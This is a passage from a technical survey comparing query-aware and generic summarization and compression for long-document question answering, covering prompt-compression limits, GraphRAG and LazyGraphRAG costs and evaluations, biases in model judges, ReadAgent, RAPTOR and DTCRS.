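In *The risk of KV cache compression*, Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for compressing a language model's working memory. If the model can pick out individual tokens sharply, no compression method without information about future queries can guarantee a better error rate than random sampling. Methods given the query distribution can do much better.

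A compromise is to set a minimum standard for each type of question, such as questions about engines or about safety equipment, because averages can hide large differences between types. In *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, Ivry (2026) measured how much compressing audio raised the error rates of models that answer questions about it. With strong compression by EnCodec, which stores sound at a low bitrate without regard to any question, one model's errors on a spoken-language test rose by 3 percentage points overall but by 25 on questions about the speaker's emotion. The test divides 5,000 questions into 47 types, so the figure for a single type is based on far fewer questions and is less certain than the overall one.

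Ivry also compared two methods on 5,580 other recordings. Deleting short stretches of the audio raised the average error rate by 2.5 points, and a milder EnCodec setting raised it by 2.6. But the deletions added 4.7 points on questions about speech and 1.5 on questions about other sounds, while EnCodec added 0.5 on speech and 5.0 on other sounds. The averages alone give no reason to prefer either method, even though the right choice depends heavily on what people will ask. Text summaries could have the same problem, since models tend to drop the same kinds of fact from every passage.

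### What a second layer does to coverage

In the ferry tree, each merging step combines four summaries into one of the same length. With four facts per summary, it receives 16 facts and keeps four. If both layers select facts at random, coverage falls from 20% to 5%, because only four of the original 80 facts remain.

A good forecast slows the loss of coverage. Suppose the 1/*i* pattern holds within each month and people ask about all months equally often. The merging step then keeps the most popular fact from each leaf, and coverage falls from 58% to 28%. With a reversed forecast, coverage falls from 6% to 1.4%.

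If the merging steps know the question, they can keep the relevant fact whenever a leaf has passed it on, so no further loss needs to occur. They can't do better than the leaves did, however:

| How the leaves choose when they lack the question | Question at the top only | Question at the merging steps too | Question at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a correct forecast | 28% | 58% | up to 100% |
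| At random | 5% | 20% | up to 100% |
| By a reversed forecast | 1.4% | 6% | up to 100% |

The last column assumes that every leaf identifies the fact needed to answer the question, which is optimistic for a bridge fact. The middle column may be more useful to designers, because giving the question to the merging steps adds little overhead and, in this example, doubles coverage even when the forecast is good.

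The same arithmetic helps explain OpenAI's results on novels. The summaries compressed the books by more than 300 to 1. If the questions had been equally likely to concern any detail, a generic tree would have answered only about one in 300, or somewhat more, since a summary can state a fact in fewer words than a novel does. The generic trees fully answered 10 in 100, which suggests that most of the questions concerned the main events, though GPT-3's memory of the books may also have helped.

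### The best possible compressor

In the examples so far, a fact is either in the summary or not, and the reader uses it perfectly. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) calculated the corresponding limits for an actual language model. Prompt compression shortens the text that a model receives while trying to preserve its answers. The compressor may see the question (query-aware) or not (query-agnostic), but the answering model always sees it.

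Two quantities describe a compressor. Its rate is the average length of the compressed text *M* divided by the length of the original *X*. Its distortion is the average difference between the correct answer *Y* and the model's output when it reads *M* and the question *Q*. The simplest measure of distortion is the proportion of wrong answers. The distortion-rate function *D*\*(*R*) gives the lowest distortion that any compressor can reach at an average rate of at most *R*:

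$$D^*(R) = \min_{P(M \mid X)} \mathbb{E}\bigl[d(Y, \phi(M, Q))\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{len}(M)}{\text{len}(X)}\right] \le R$$

Here *φ* is the answering model and *d* is the measure of distortion. The compressor is a table, *P*(*M* | *X*), of the probabilities of replacing each text *X* with each possible shorter version *M*. A query-aware compressor has a larger table, *P*(*M* | *X*, *Q*), with separate probabilities for each question *Q*.

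The distortion and the rate are both weighted sums of the probabilities in the table, so this is a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem. There are too many possible versions to solve it directly, but Nagle and colleagues found an equivalent form that is easier to solve. For each text, it selects the version with the lowest sum of distortion and *λ* times the rate, where *λ* sets the penalty on length. A higher *λ* leads to shorter versions, and the solution uses the *λ* at which the average length meets the limit. Only versions that minimize the sum for some *λ* can be chosen, so the rest can be ignored.

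This form also makes it clear why the question helps. For a given text and price, a query-agnostic compressor has to pick one version for all questions, while a query-aware one can pick a version for each. With *r*(*m*) for the rate of version *m*,

$$\sum_q P(q)\,\min_m \bigl[d(m,q) + \lambda\, r(m)\bigr] \;\le\; \min_m \sum_q P(q)\,\bigl[d(m,q) + \lambda\, r(m)\bigr]$$

The two sides are equal only if a single version is best for every question. In Ivry's example of a large gap, a recording contains two independent facts and each question is about one of them. If each fact takes 10 bits, the query-agnostic compressor has to keep 20 bits and the query-aware one only 10. Ivry notes that in a real system this advantage can disappear or reverse, for instance because both questions depend on the same part of the recording or because the answering model can't use what the compressor kept.

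When the question is known, the summary's length can also vary with it. For example, one question about the ferry log might need 10 words of the log, and another, equally likely, might need 90. If every summary has exactly 50 words, the first has 40 to spare and the second is 40 short. If the length only has to average 50 words, both questions can be answered. Nagle and colleagues prove that a limit on the average length is never worse than the same limit on every question. Zhou and colleagues' rule that a leaf with nothing relevant returns "NO INFORMATION" is an extreme case of varying the length.

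A compressor that does not see the question can still vary the length of its output from text to text, and sometimes that may be enough. *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026) describes RDTok, which compresses images for a model in this way. It measures how much compressing each part of an image changes the model's output, then gives more space to the parts that change it most. RDTok was as accurate as a method that reads the question. When a smaller model captioned photographs, RDTok changed its output 37 to 47% less than giving every part the same space did. Images may be easier to compress this way than a log full of unrelated entries, because neighbouring parts of a photograph often resemble each other.

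### How close real compressors come

Nagle and colleagues used very short texts because calculating the exact limit required running the answering model on every possible shorter version of each text. Their prompts were strings of 4 to 10 zeros and ones, in which each symbol had a 90% chance of repeating the one before. The seven questions asked for the number of ones, the number of zeros, the longest run of one symbol, the number of switches between 0 and 1, the next bit, whether the number of ones was odd, and whether the string was a palindrome. The answering model was Mistral 7B, which they trained on such strings and then left unchanged. They tested the compressors on 1,400 cases, 200 for each question.

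All six compressors work by deleting tokens. One of them, LLMLingua-2, uses a trained classifier to decide which tokens to keep, without seeing the question. Nagle and colleagues built two query-aware versions of it. QuerySelect keeps a fixed proportion of the tokens, while Adaptive QuerySelect keeps every token that the classifier scores above a threshold, so its output varies in length.

QuerySelect did much better on average than LLMLingua-2, but only Adaptive QuerySelect beat the best possible query-agnostic compressor. On one question, Adaptive QuerySelect matched the best possible query-aware compressor. The other query-aware methods lost more through poor selection than they gained from using the question.

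LLMLingua Query, a query-aware version of an older method, had mixed results and did markedly worse than the original on one question. The original ignores the question and keeps the symbols that are hardest to predict. In these strings, those are the places where 0 changes to 1 or back, which were exactly what was needed to answer that question. Using the question to choose symbols therefore had little room to help, and it apparently made the selection worse.

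Query-aware compression looks easier with the strings than it would be for a leaf. A compressor that sees the whole string and the question can compute the answer and send a shorter string with the same answer. If the question is how many ones are in 110011111, it can send seven ones. Similarly, Alice can send a single bit once she knows the question. A leaf sees only its own chunk, so it can rarely compute the final answer by itself.

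The theoretical limits are also optimistic, because the calculation uses the correct answers to pick whichever compressed version leads the model to them. The best versions caused fewer errors than the full prompts. Nagle and colleagues take this as a sign that compression can improve answers, as other studies have found. But some of these versions may have done better only because the program could try them all and check the results against the correct answers.

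A second test used a very small sample of ten sentences, each at most 15 tokens long, such as "After dinner, the cat chased a mouse around the house", with four questions per sentence. The best deletions kept roughly 30% of the tokens when the compressor knew the question and 60% when it didn't. The model gave much better answers from these shortened versions than from the full sentences. The real compressors were far from either limit, and even those that knew the question did much worse than the best possible compressor that didn't. Nagle and colleagues suspect the compressors' training data, because GPT-4 had decided which words to keep and its choices weren't always the best ones.

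The third test used NarrativeQA's Wikipedia plot summaries instead of the full stories. A text of several hundred tokens has too many possible shortened versions to try them all, so Nagle and colleagues searched for good ones, using up to 4,000 model calls per text. The search divided each summary into about 40 blocks, removed one block at a time, and continued from the five most promising versions. The true limit must be at least as good as the best result the search found.

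When the search used the question, it found far better compressed versions than any existing compressor. Without the question, it did worse than the LLMLingua-2 family at most lengths. That may be partly because some compressors in that family use the question, and deleting whole blocks may also have been too crude to approach the limit. The test therefore shows that query-aware compressors have a lot of room for improvement, but it gives a less reliable estimate of how much knowing the question helps.

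### From deleted tokens to written summaries

A leaf writes new sentences, whereas these compressors only delete. On the binary strings, Nagle and colleagues also calculated the query-agnostic limit for compressors that may write any shorter string, and it was nearly the same as the limit for deletion. They conclude that deletion has no fundamental disadvantage, which seems doubtful for ordinary text. With only two symbols, deletion can produce almost any short string, but it can't turn a month of log entries into "seven engine faults, all repaired" unless those words already appear in that order. A writer can fit more into the same space, so the limits for deletion don't apply to written summaries. The index bound still applies, because it holds however Alice writes her message.

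Written summaries can also contain statements that are not in the source, like the marriage proposal in OpenAI's summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. Deletion can distort a text too, for instance by removing the word "not", but it adds nothing. If distortion is just the proportion of wrong answers, a misleading summary counts the same as one that omits the answer. The difference matters in a summary tree because a later step can detect that an answer is missing but may have no sign that an answer is false.

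The limits also assume a fixed answering model, as is the case for someone who pays to use a company's model. The designer of a summary tree may be able to do better by changing the instructions for the upper steps or choosing a different model to read the summaries. But the calculation covers only one round of compression, while a leaf's output must be useful to a merging step that will compress it again. Nobody has calculated the limit for a whole tree.

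Some compressors write new text without seeing the question. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) cites Cmprsr, a 2025 system trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite prompts in fewer words. Its output can be prepared in advance and suits prompt caching, in which a provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later requests. A query-aware compressor produces a different text for every question, so the provider can't reuse it. Conditioning on the question therefore adds computation at the answering model as well as at the leaves.

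## Summaries written before or after the question in GraphRAG and LazyGraphRAG

Microsoft has built two systems that answer questions about large collections of documents. GraphRAG has a language model summarize the whole collection in advance. LazyGraphRAG waits for the question and then summarizes only the passages that seem relevant to it.

GraphRAG and LazyGraphRAG are forms of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up material for a question and a language model answers from it. Ordinary RAG, called vector RAG, converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, then retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works well when a few passages contain the answer. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphRAG for questions about an entire collection, such as "What are the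 main themes in the dataset?", which no single passage answers.

### How GraphRAG prepares its summaries

At index time, the program splits the documents into 600-token chunks that overlap by 100 tokens. A model reads each chunk and lists its entities (such as people, places and organizations), the relationships between them and, optionally, factual claims about them. From a passage about a chipmaker's first week on the stock exchange, it might extract the company NeoChip, its former owner Quantum Systems, and the years Quantum Systems owned it. The program then asks the model whether it missed any entities and, if it did, to extract them. These extraction steps are the leaves of the pipeline, since no later step reads the original text.

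The program next merges the extracts into a graph. Entities with exactly the same name become one node, relationships become links, and a model condenses the descriptions collected for each node and link. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, and divides those into smaller communities until it can divide them no further.

Finally, a model summarizes each community, starting with the smallest. It receives the descriptions of the community's entities and links, best-connected first, until they fill a window of 8,000 tokens. If a larger community's descriptions don't fit, the program replaces some of them with the shorter summaries of the communities inside it.

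A graph built without the question can sometimes preserve a bridge fact. In the ferry log, if the leaves for March and June both extracted an entity called "fuel filter", the program would merge the two entities, and one description could mention both the finer mesh and the clogging. But the default prompt is written to extract named entities, so a leaf might not extract the filter.

The prompt for community summaries also contains its own question. It specifies a report on the entities' legal compliance, technical capabilities, reputation and noteworthy claims, with a rating from 0 to 10 for the severity of their impact. Such a report would suit an analyst assessing risks better than someone asking what podcast guests think about privacy laws.

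The user's question first appears after all these summaries, including those at the leaves, have been written. The program takes the summaries from one level of the hierarchy, shuffles them and divides them into batches. For each batch, a model writes a partial answer to the question and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers that score 0, much as Zhou and colleagues' system ignores "NO INFORMATION", and adds the rest to a new context window, highest score first, until it is full. A model then writes the final answer to the question from the partial answers in that window.

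### Generic summaries against leaves that know the question

Edge and colleagues also tested a version without a graph, which applies the same map-reduce procedure directly to the source text. Its lowest summarizers are given the question, so comparing it with GraphRAG is close to a test of whether the lower layers need the question.

The GraphRAG evaluation used about 1 million tokens of transcripts from the podcast *Behind the Tech* and about 1.7 million tokens of news articles. From a short description of each collection, a model generated five hypothetical users, five tasks per user and five questions per task, making 125 questions for each collection. The questions had to require an understanding of the whole collection rather than specific low-level facts.

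There were no reference answers, so a model compared the answers in pairs on four criteria. Comprehensiveness is how fully an answer covers the question, diversity is how varied its perspectives are, and empowerment is how well it helps a reader reach an informed judgment. Directness is how specifically and clearly an answer addresses the question, and it served as a check because a broad answer should usually lose on it. Each comparison ran five times, and a tie counted as half a win.

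The table shows GraphRAG's win rates (%) over the graph-free version, with podcasts first and news second. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 50%. C0 uses the few broad summaries at the root of the hierarchy, and C3 uses the many detailed ones at the lowest level.

| | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 50 / 56 | 52 / 59* | 57* / 62* | 56* / 64* |
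| Diversity | 50 / 47 | 50 / 55 | 57* / 56 | 54 / 60* |
| Empowerment | 41* / 42* | 45* / 50 | 48 / 50 | 49 / 52 |
| Directness | 45* / 45* | 48 / 47* | 49 / 48 | 48 / 48 |
| Thousands of tokens read per question | 27 / 40 | 226 / 353 | 566 / 981 | 746 / 1,140 |

The graph-free version read 1,015,000 tokens per question for the podcasts and 1,708,000 for the news. Even so, giving the question to its lowest summarizers gave it no advantage in comprehensiveness or diversity over the detailed generic summaries, which did slightly better.

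However, C3 is a weak test of what generic leaf summaries lose, because its summaries are still about 74% as long as the podcasts and 67% as long as the news. The root summaries are a better test, since they compress the podcasts by 38 to 1 and the news by 43 to 1, close to the 40 to 1 of the ferry example. They did about as well on comprehensiveness and diversity but lost on empowerment and directness. Edge and colleagues had a model analyze the judge's reasons on empowerment, and it identified specific examples, quotes and citations as factors, which short generic summaries have little room for.

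To check the judge, Edge and colleagues also counted the distinct factual claims in each answer. GraphRAG's answers averaged 32 to 34 claims, the graph-free version's 31 to 33, and vector RAG's 25 to 27. GraphRAG and the graph-free version did not differ significantly in the number or variety of their claims. The judge clearly preferred one answer on comprehensiveness in only a third of the comparisons, and in those the claim counts matched its preference 78% of the time.

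None of these measures shows whether an answer is correct or what it leaves out. The judge received the question and both answers but not the source, so it could not detect a fact missing from both. The questions also favoured generic summaries because they were designed to avoid the details such summaries tend to drop.

### What else differed between the two versions

The graph brings together facts about the same entity from different documents, whereas the graph-free version shuffles the source chunks into batches that might contain pieces of a dozen unrelated podcast episodes. GraphRAG's lead at the lower levels could come from this better grouping, and generic leaf summaries without a graph might have done worse.

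GraphRAG's leaves also read less text at a time, 600 tokens, while those of the graph-free version filled an 8,000-token window. In a separate test by Edge and colleagues, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token ones. Small chunks may help a leaf extract more whether or not its prompt includes the question.

The final step could be another bottleneck. At 8,000 tokens per batch, the graph-free version produces about 127 partial answers for the podcasts, compared with about 93 at C3 and 4 at C0. If each were 300 tokens long, only about 26 would fit in the last window. Some relevant details from the question-conditioned leaves may therefore never have reached the final step.

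The prompts for every version also invited the model to add relevant general knowledge, which could make the answers more alike by filling gaps in the retrieved material. A fairer test, which Edge and colleagues did not run, would keep the graph, chunk size and number of partial answers the same and give the question to only half of the extraction steps.

### How LazyGraphRAG waits for the question

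Microsoft's announcement of *LazyGraphRAG* (2024) describes an index built without a language model. Ordinary language-processing software finds the noun phrases in each chunk and links those that occur together. An algorithm then divides the resulting graph into communities, but the index includes no summaries of them.

When a question arrives, a model splits it into three to five sub-questions. For each sub-question, the program ranks the chunks by how similar their embeddings are to that of the sub-question, then ranks each community by its best chunks. A cheap model then checks whether the top chunks in each community are relevant, starting with the highest-ranked community. If several communities in a row contain no relevant chunks, the program tests smaller communities within those that did.

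The relevance-test budget limits the number of these tests and is split equally among the sub-questions, so a budget of 500 gives each of five sub-questions up to 100 tests. A model then uses the sub-question to extract claims from the relevant chunks, the program keeps the best claims that fit in the window, and a final call writes the answer. Every summarizing step takes the user's question into account, but the system no longer reads the whole collection. Microsoft's evaluation used 5,590 news articles. If each article makes at least one chunk and each test covers one chunk, a budget of 500 reaches at most 9% of the articles.

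In the ferry example, the June chunk would probably rank high because it describes the power failure. If the software has linked it to the March chunk through the phrase "fuel filter", the two may fall in the same community, and the March chunk might then be tested too. The cheap model could still miss the March chunk's relevance, just as a leaf summarizer given the question could.

Microsoft compared LazyGraphRAG with GraphRAG, vector RAG and RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries and also allows searches of its lower levels. The test used 100 synthetic questions, half about specific facts and half about the whole collection. A model judged the answers on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment. The criteria did not include directness, on which GraphRAG had lost to vector RAG.

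Indexing for LazyGraphRAG cost the same as for vector RAG and 0.1% as much as for GraphRAG. With 100 relevance tests and a cheap model throughout, LazyGraphRAG roughly matched GraphRAG on questions about the whole collection, at less than 1/700 of the cost per question. With 500 tests and a stronger model for the answers, it cost 4% as much per question as GraphRAG at level C2 and beat every other system on both kinds of question. Part of the saving comes from cheaper models, so the cost figures don't isolate the effect of waiting for the question before summarizing.

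Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* (2025) introduced a set of testing tools and a larger evaluation, which used 1,397 health news articles and 200 generated questions in four classes. The questions ranged from "Why are junior doctors in South Korea striking in February 2024?" to ones about public health challenges across the whole collection. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and relevance, with six trials per question. Three versions of LazyGraphRAG were each compared with eight other systems on each class and won all 96 comparisons, 95 of them by a statistically significant margin.

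Microsoft also tested LazyGraphRAG against vector RAG with a million-token window, which held most of the articles. LazyGraphRAG still had higher win rates throughout, though its lead in relevance on the most specific questions was not significant. A larger budget was usually better, but on those questions a budget of 50 tests slightly outperformed one of 200, probably because fewer chunks were relevant.

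These results favour summarizing after the question arrives, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. Vector RAG also uses the question to select passages and gives them to the model unsummarized, but it did worse than LazyGraphRAG. LazyGraphRAG's sub-questions, relevance tests and community structure may account for much of its lead over vector RAG and GraphRAG.

### When the prepared summaries pay for themselves

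Preparing summaries saves money only if answering from them is cheaper than the alternative. Let *I* be the cost of building the index, *c*<sub>raw</sub> the cost of answering one question from the source text and *c*<sub>sum</sub> the cost of answering it from the summaries. The summaries pay for themselves after

$$k^* = \frac{I}{c_{\text{raw}} - c_{\text{sum}}}$$

questions. Edge and colleagues report the tokens read per question, but for the index they give only the time, which was 281 minutes for the podcasts. Their account with OpenAI allowed up to 2 million tokens a minute, so the index can't have used more than 562 million. The true figure is probably far lower. A full set of community summaries at all four levels would take at most 2,680 calls of 8,000 tokens each, or about 21 times the length of the podcasts, and extraction adds a few more readings. The following table gives the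 break-even point against the graph-free version for three possible index costs.

| Tokens used to build the podcast index | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 readings of the podcasts (5 million) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 25 readings (25 million) | 26 | 33 | 57 | 95 |
| The most the account allowed (562 million) | 569 | 713 | 1,252 | 2,094 |

So the root summaries probably break even within a few dozen questions, and the detailed ones within about a hundred. These figures count only tokens in the retrieved material. Providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and building the index requires a lot of writing, which would raise the break-even point.

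At Microsoft's prices, GraphRAG with its prepared summaries costs more than LazyGraphRAG for any number of questions. If *I* is the cost of GraphRAG's indexing and *Q* is the cost of one GraphRAG question at level C2, then *k* questions cost *I* + *kQ* with GraphRAG and 0.001*I* + 0.04*kQ* with LazyGraphRAG. Using the root summaries, which contain 4 to 5% as many tokens as those at C2, would hardly help, because a question would still cost about as much as with LazyGraphRAG at a budget of 500.

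GraphRAG rereads a whole level of summaries for each question, so it uses compute both to prepare the summaries and to answer from them. The usual argument for amortization assumes instead that a question needs only the top of a finished tree. Microsoft has also introduced a version that uses less compute by choosing which community summaries to read, and the 4% figure doesn't apply to that version.

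Microsoft still sees reasons to prepare summaries in advance. People can read and share them as reports without asking a question, and Microsoft expects LazyGraphRAG's search to work even better on top of a prepared index. It recommends LazyGraphRAG for one-off questions, exploratory work and collections that keep changing. In such collections, new documents can make prepared summaries out of date before they have been used enough to justify preparing them.

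### Whether model judges inflate the win rates

Most of the quality figures above come from a model choosing between two answers. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* by comparing two sets of answers from the same system, LightRAG, which is also graph-based. Neither set should have won by much, but one won 90% of the comparisons because its answers were longer and came first in the prompt.

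Order alone could change win rates by more than 30 percentage points. Length had an even larger effect, and a 25-token difference between answers of about 200 tokens could produce a gap of over 50 points. Results also varied between repeated trials. In five runs of one comparison, each system won twice and one run was a tie.

Zeng and colleagues then judged every pair of answers in both orders, adjusted them to similar lengths and ran 25 trials. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's win rate over vector RAG was 39%, whereas its developers had reported 67%. Microsoft's GraphRAG stayed ahead of vector RAG, but by less than 8 points on average across three collections. Removing bias doesn't explain all of the smaller lead, because two thirds of the questions concerned a single entity or relationship, where GraphRAG helps less. Matching lengths may also remove a real advantage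 if an answer is longer because it covers more.

Edge and colleagues avoided some of these problems by allowing ties and repeating each comparison, though they don't mention swapping the order of the answers. Length is unlikely to explain much of GraphRAG's small lead over the graph-free version, since their answers contained similar numbers of claims. But vector RAG's answers contained about a fifth fewer claims, so length may have inflated the 72 to 83% win rates in comprehensiveness reported for GraphRAG and the graph-free version over vector RAG.

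*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) found an equally strong effect of order. On summaries of meetings, GPT-4o rated GraphRAG's local search (a mode that looks up particular entities) more comprehensive 97% of the time when its answer came first and 12% when it came second. Order still affected the newer GPT-5.4's ratings, but less.

Averaged over both orders, GPT-5.4 preferred GraphRAG's global search, which uses community summaries, to vector RAG in 3% of comparisons for comprehensiveness and 57% for diversity. The comprehensiveness result contradicts the original one. But the questions were more specific, and Han and colleagues retrieved the community summaries most similar to the question instead of running map-reduce over all of them, so the original claim about broad questions could still be true.

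Tests with known answers give better evidence about lost details. On detail questions in NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, Han and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for vector RAG and 31% for global search. On the news collection Edge and colleagues used, global search did better than vector RAG on questions that compare articles (64% against 58%) or involve the order of events (53% against 31%). But when the articles didn't contain the answer, vector RAG correctly reported this 96% of the time and global search 19%. Summaries written without the question seem to give the model enough related material to answer when it shouldn't.

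BenchmarkQED addresses part of the criticism. Microsoft alternated the order of the answers, ran repeated trials and included specific questions, but its announcement doesn't mention correcting for length. BenchmarkQED appeared in the same month as Zeng and colleagues' paper and isn't a reply to it. LazyGraphRAG's developers also designed the test, though they have released the tools and data so others can repeat it. Swapping the order has since become a common precaution. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and it checks a sample with a judge from a different company.

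Zeng and colleagues found that GraphRAG used 326,200 tokens per question and took 26 seconds, compared with 4,213 tokens and 12 seconds for vector RAG. Han and colleagues needed 41 times as long to build GraphRAG's index as an ordinary one. Neither independent study tested LazyGraphRAG, so the evidence for its quality and low cost still comes from Microsoft.

### Where both systems stand in 2026

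Microsoft offers both GraphRAG and LazyGraphRAG through Microsoft Discovery, a platform for scientific research that uses AI agents, according to the *GraphRAG* project page. In June 2025 it also added LazyGraphRAG to a public preview of Azure Local services. The GraphRAG library is still open source, and a copy of its GitHub record shows work on version 3 in December 2025 and January 2026, but Microsoft has archived a companion project that let developers run the library as a service on Azure. Other developers have also adopted the lazy approach. The independent library *graphrag-core 0.2.0*, for instance, includes components that extract noun phrases without a language model and retrieve text without summarizing it first.

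## Summary trees that keep the original text within reach

When GraphRAG answers a broad question, every step that receives the question uses only summaries, so it can't recover a fact that the extraction steps missed. Other systems keep the original text available and let the model return to it after the question arrives. The model can then recover facts that a generic summary omits, but the summary must also show the model where to look.

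If the March leaf omits the fuel filter in an ordinary summary tree, that fact is lost, meaning that no later step can reach it. A fact is hidden if the pipeline could still open the page that contains it but nothing in the summaries points to that page. How often a system finds hidden facts depends on how it chooses what to reread.

### Pages, gists and look-ups in ReadAgent

*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ReadAgent, a Google DeepMind system for texts that exceed a model's context window. It uses only prompts and needs no training. The program shows the model up to 600 words at a time and asks it to choose a natural place to stop, such as the end of a scene. The text between two stops becomes a "page" of at least 280 words. The model then shortens each page into a gist, without seeing any question, and the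 program joins the numbered gists in order. ReadAgent has no merging steps, so the gists form a single layer of leaf summaries.

When a question arrives, the model reads it together with all the gists and names the pages to reread. The program replaces the gists of those pages with their full text, and the model answers from the combined text. In the parallel version, the model requests all its pages at once. In the sequential version, it reads one page before deciding whether to request another.

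Lee and colleagues tested ReadAgent on 2,086 QuALITY questions about 230 articles, using PaLM 2-L, which has an 8,000-token context window. The articles averaged 4,122 words, and their gists averaged 650.

| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gists only | 77.5% |
| Gists and one page | 84.1% |
| Gists and up to two pages | 86.2% |
| Gists and up to six pages, requested one at a time | 87.2% |
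| The four pages most similar to the question, without gists | 84.9% |
| The whole article | 85.8% |

Reading only the gists scored 8.3 points lower than reading the whole article, and rereading a single page recovered 6.6 of those points. The gists were therefore usually good enough to locate the page with the missing answer.

Page size had a similar effect. When the maximum page length rose from 400 to 1,200 words, the gists became more compressed, and accuracy from gists alone fell by 4.9 points. With up to five look-ups, it fell by only 1.2 points, though each look-up returned more text with longer pages.

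Results on web pages show most clearly that gists work better as an index than as a source of answers. In one set of tasks, the model had to pick the right button or field on a real website. It chose correctly 22% of the time from the raw page code, which the program cut off if it was too long, and 12% of the time from gists alone. When it used the gists to choose up to five sections to reread, it was right 34% of the time.

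Look-ups made less difference on some other texts. For NarrativeQA's books, which average about 71,000 words, a model judged 56% of answers from gists alone to be exact matches, 60% with one page reread, and 54% with the four best pages from a keyword search. NarrativeQA's questions come from plot summaries, which helps gists. On QMSum, a set of questions about meeting transcripts, gists alone scored 40%. Parallel look-ups brought no clear improvement, but sequential look-ups raised the score to 47%. Many QMSum tasks require a summary of the meeting, and the model often reread nothing for those.

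The gists save work only if people ask enough questions about the same article. At about nine questions per article, ReadAgent with up to two look-ups processed 20% fewer words than reading the whole article for every question. Dividing an article into pages and writing the gists takes between 2 and 3.1 readings of it, so ReadAgent breaks even at about five or six questions.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues distinguish Unconditional ReadAgent, which writes generic gists, from Conditional ReadAgent, which would include the question in the gisting prompt. They tested only the unconditional version, so their results don't show how many of the remaining errors including the question would have prevented.

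### Searching a tree of generic summaries

RAPTOR, which Sarthi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the generic summary tree that later systems most often use for comparison. It builds the whole tree at index time. It cuts a document into chunks and groups those with similar embeddings, even if they are far apart in the text. A model summarizes each group, and RAPTOR then groups and summarizes the summaries in the same way.

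At query time, the usual search ignores the tree's shape and ranks all the summaries and original chunks by their similarity to the question. It then passes on the best ones that fit within a token limit. An omission from a summary does no harm if the search finds the original chunk. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal, 2026) reports that RAPTOR, with GPT-4 answering, scored 82.6% on QuALITY, the best result at the time. In *Improving Long-Context Summarization with Multi-Granularity Retrieval Optimization*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) also build their tree before the question arrives, then use the question to rerank the search results.

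A model can also start at the top of a tree and choose a branch at each level, as the MemWalker system does. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt MemWalker with PaLM 2-L, it scored 66.7% on QuALITY, well below the score from their gists without any look-up, and about 12% of its searches never finished. They note that the top levels preserve little detail, and that an agent that has descended to the first leaf may struggle to get back up and reach the last. The rebuilt version may be weaker than the original, though MemWalker's developers also reported that 8.6% of searches failed.

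### How DTCRS builds a tree around the question

RAPTOR uses the question only during the search. DTCRS, which Luo and colleagues designed to group chunks around sub-questions, uses the question earlier. The model first writes a table of contents for the document, then uses this table both to decide whether to build a tree and to write the sub-questions. If the model decides against a tree, the program retrieves the five chunks most similar to the question.

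Otherwise, each group starts from the embedding of one sub-question, and the model summarizes each group in at most 100 tokens. Higher layers group the summaries without using the sub-questions.

However, the question may not affect what the leaves write. The paper's appendix describes the summary prompt only as a request for a concise summary of the context. The table of contents is also a generic summary, written before the model considers the question. If it lists March's safety inspection but not the filter change, the model is less likely to write a sub-question about filters.

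The table shows F1 scores on QASPER with GPT-4o-mini. Answers to extractive questions appear word for word in the paper, while answers to abstractive ones need new wording. The last column also includes questions that the paper doesn't answer.

| Method | Extractive | Abstractive | Yes/no | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search without a tree | 29.6 | 13.0 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| RAPTOR | 24.4 | 17.2 | 87.2 | 34.5 |
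| DTCRS, with a tree for every question | 28.0 | 22.9 | 90.1 | 37.2 |
| DTCRS, with a tree only when needed | 41.3 | 23.6 | 88.2 | 44.5 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the clearest evidence on whether the question helps, since both systems build a tree every time. Using the question to form the groups added 5.7 points on abstractive questions and 2.7 overall. With a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it added 2.5 points on abstractive questions but lowered the overall score by 0.9.

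The 41.3 on extractive questions is harder to explain. Luo and colleagues attribute it to sending those questions to ordinary passage search, which suits them better. But ordinary search scored 29.6 on its own, and the tree scored 28.0. To reach 41.3 by choosing between the two, the model would have to be very good at picking the better method for each question, which seems unlikely from only the question and a table of contents. Another possible explanation is that the baseline ran with different settings.

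DTCRS's 2.8-point lead over RAPTOR in the main QASPER test also depends on the settings. When Luo and colleagues varied two parameters of the step that simplifies the embeddings before grouping, DTCRS's score ranged from 56.3 to 60.8, a spread of 4.5 points.

DTCRS built its summary layers in 41 seconds on average, compared with 214 for RAPTOR, because it wrote about 5 summaries instead of 64. These times exclude preprocessing. But RAPTOR builds its tree once per document, while DTCRS builds a new one for each question that needs it, so by the sixth such question DTCRS has spent more time in total. If only one question in five needs a tree, DTCRS's total time exceeds RAPTOR's after about 26 questions.

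### Whether the summaries need to say anything

A summary in a searchable tree can both guide the search and supply text for the answer. Jayraj and colleagues tried to separate these functions with NavTree, which uses its upper nodes only to guide the search.

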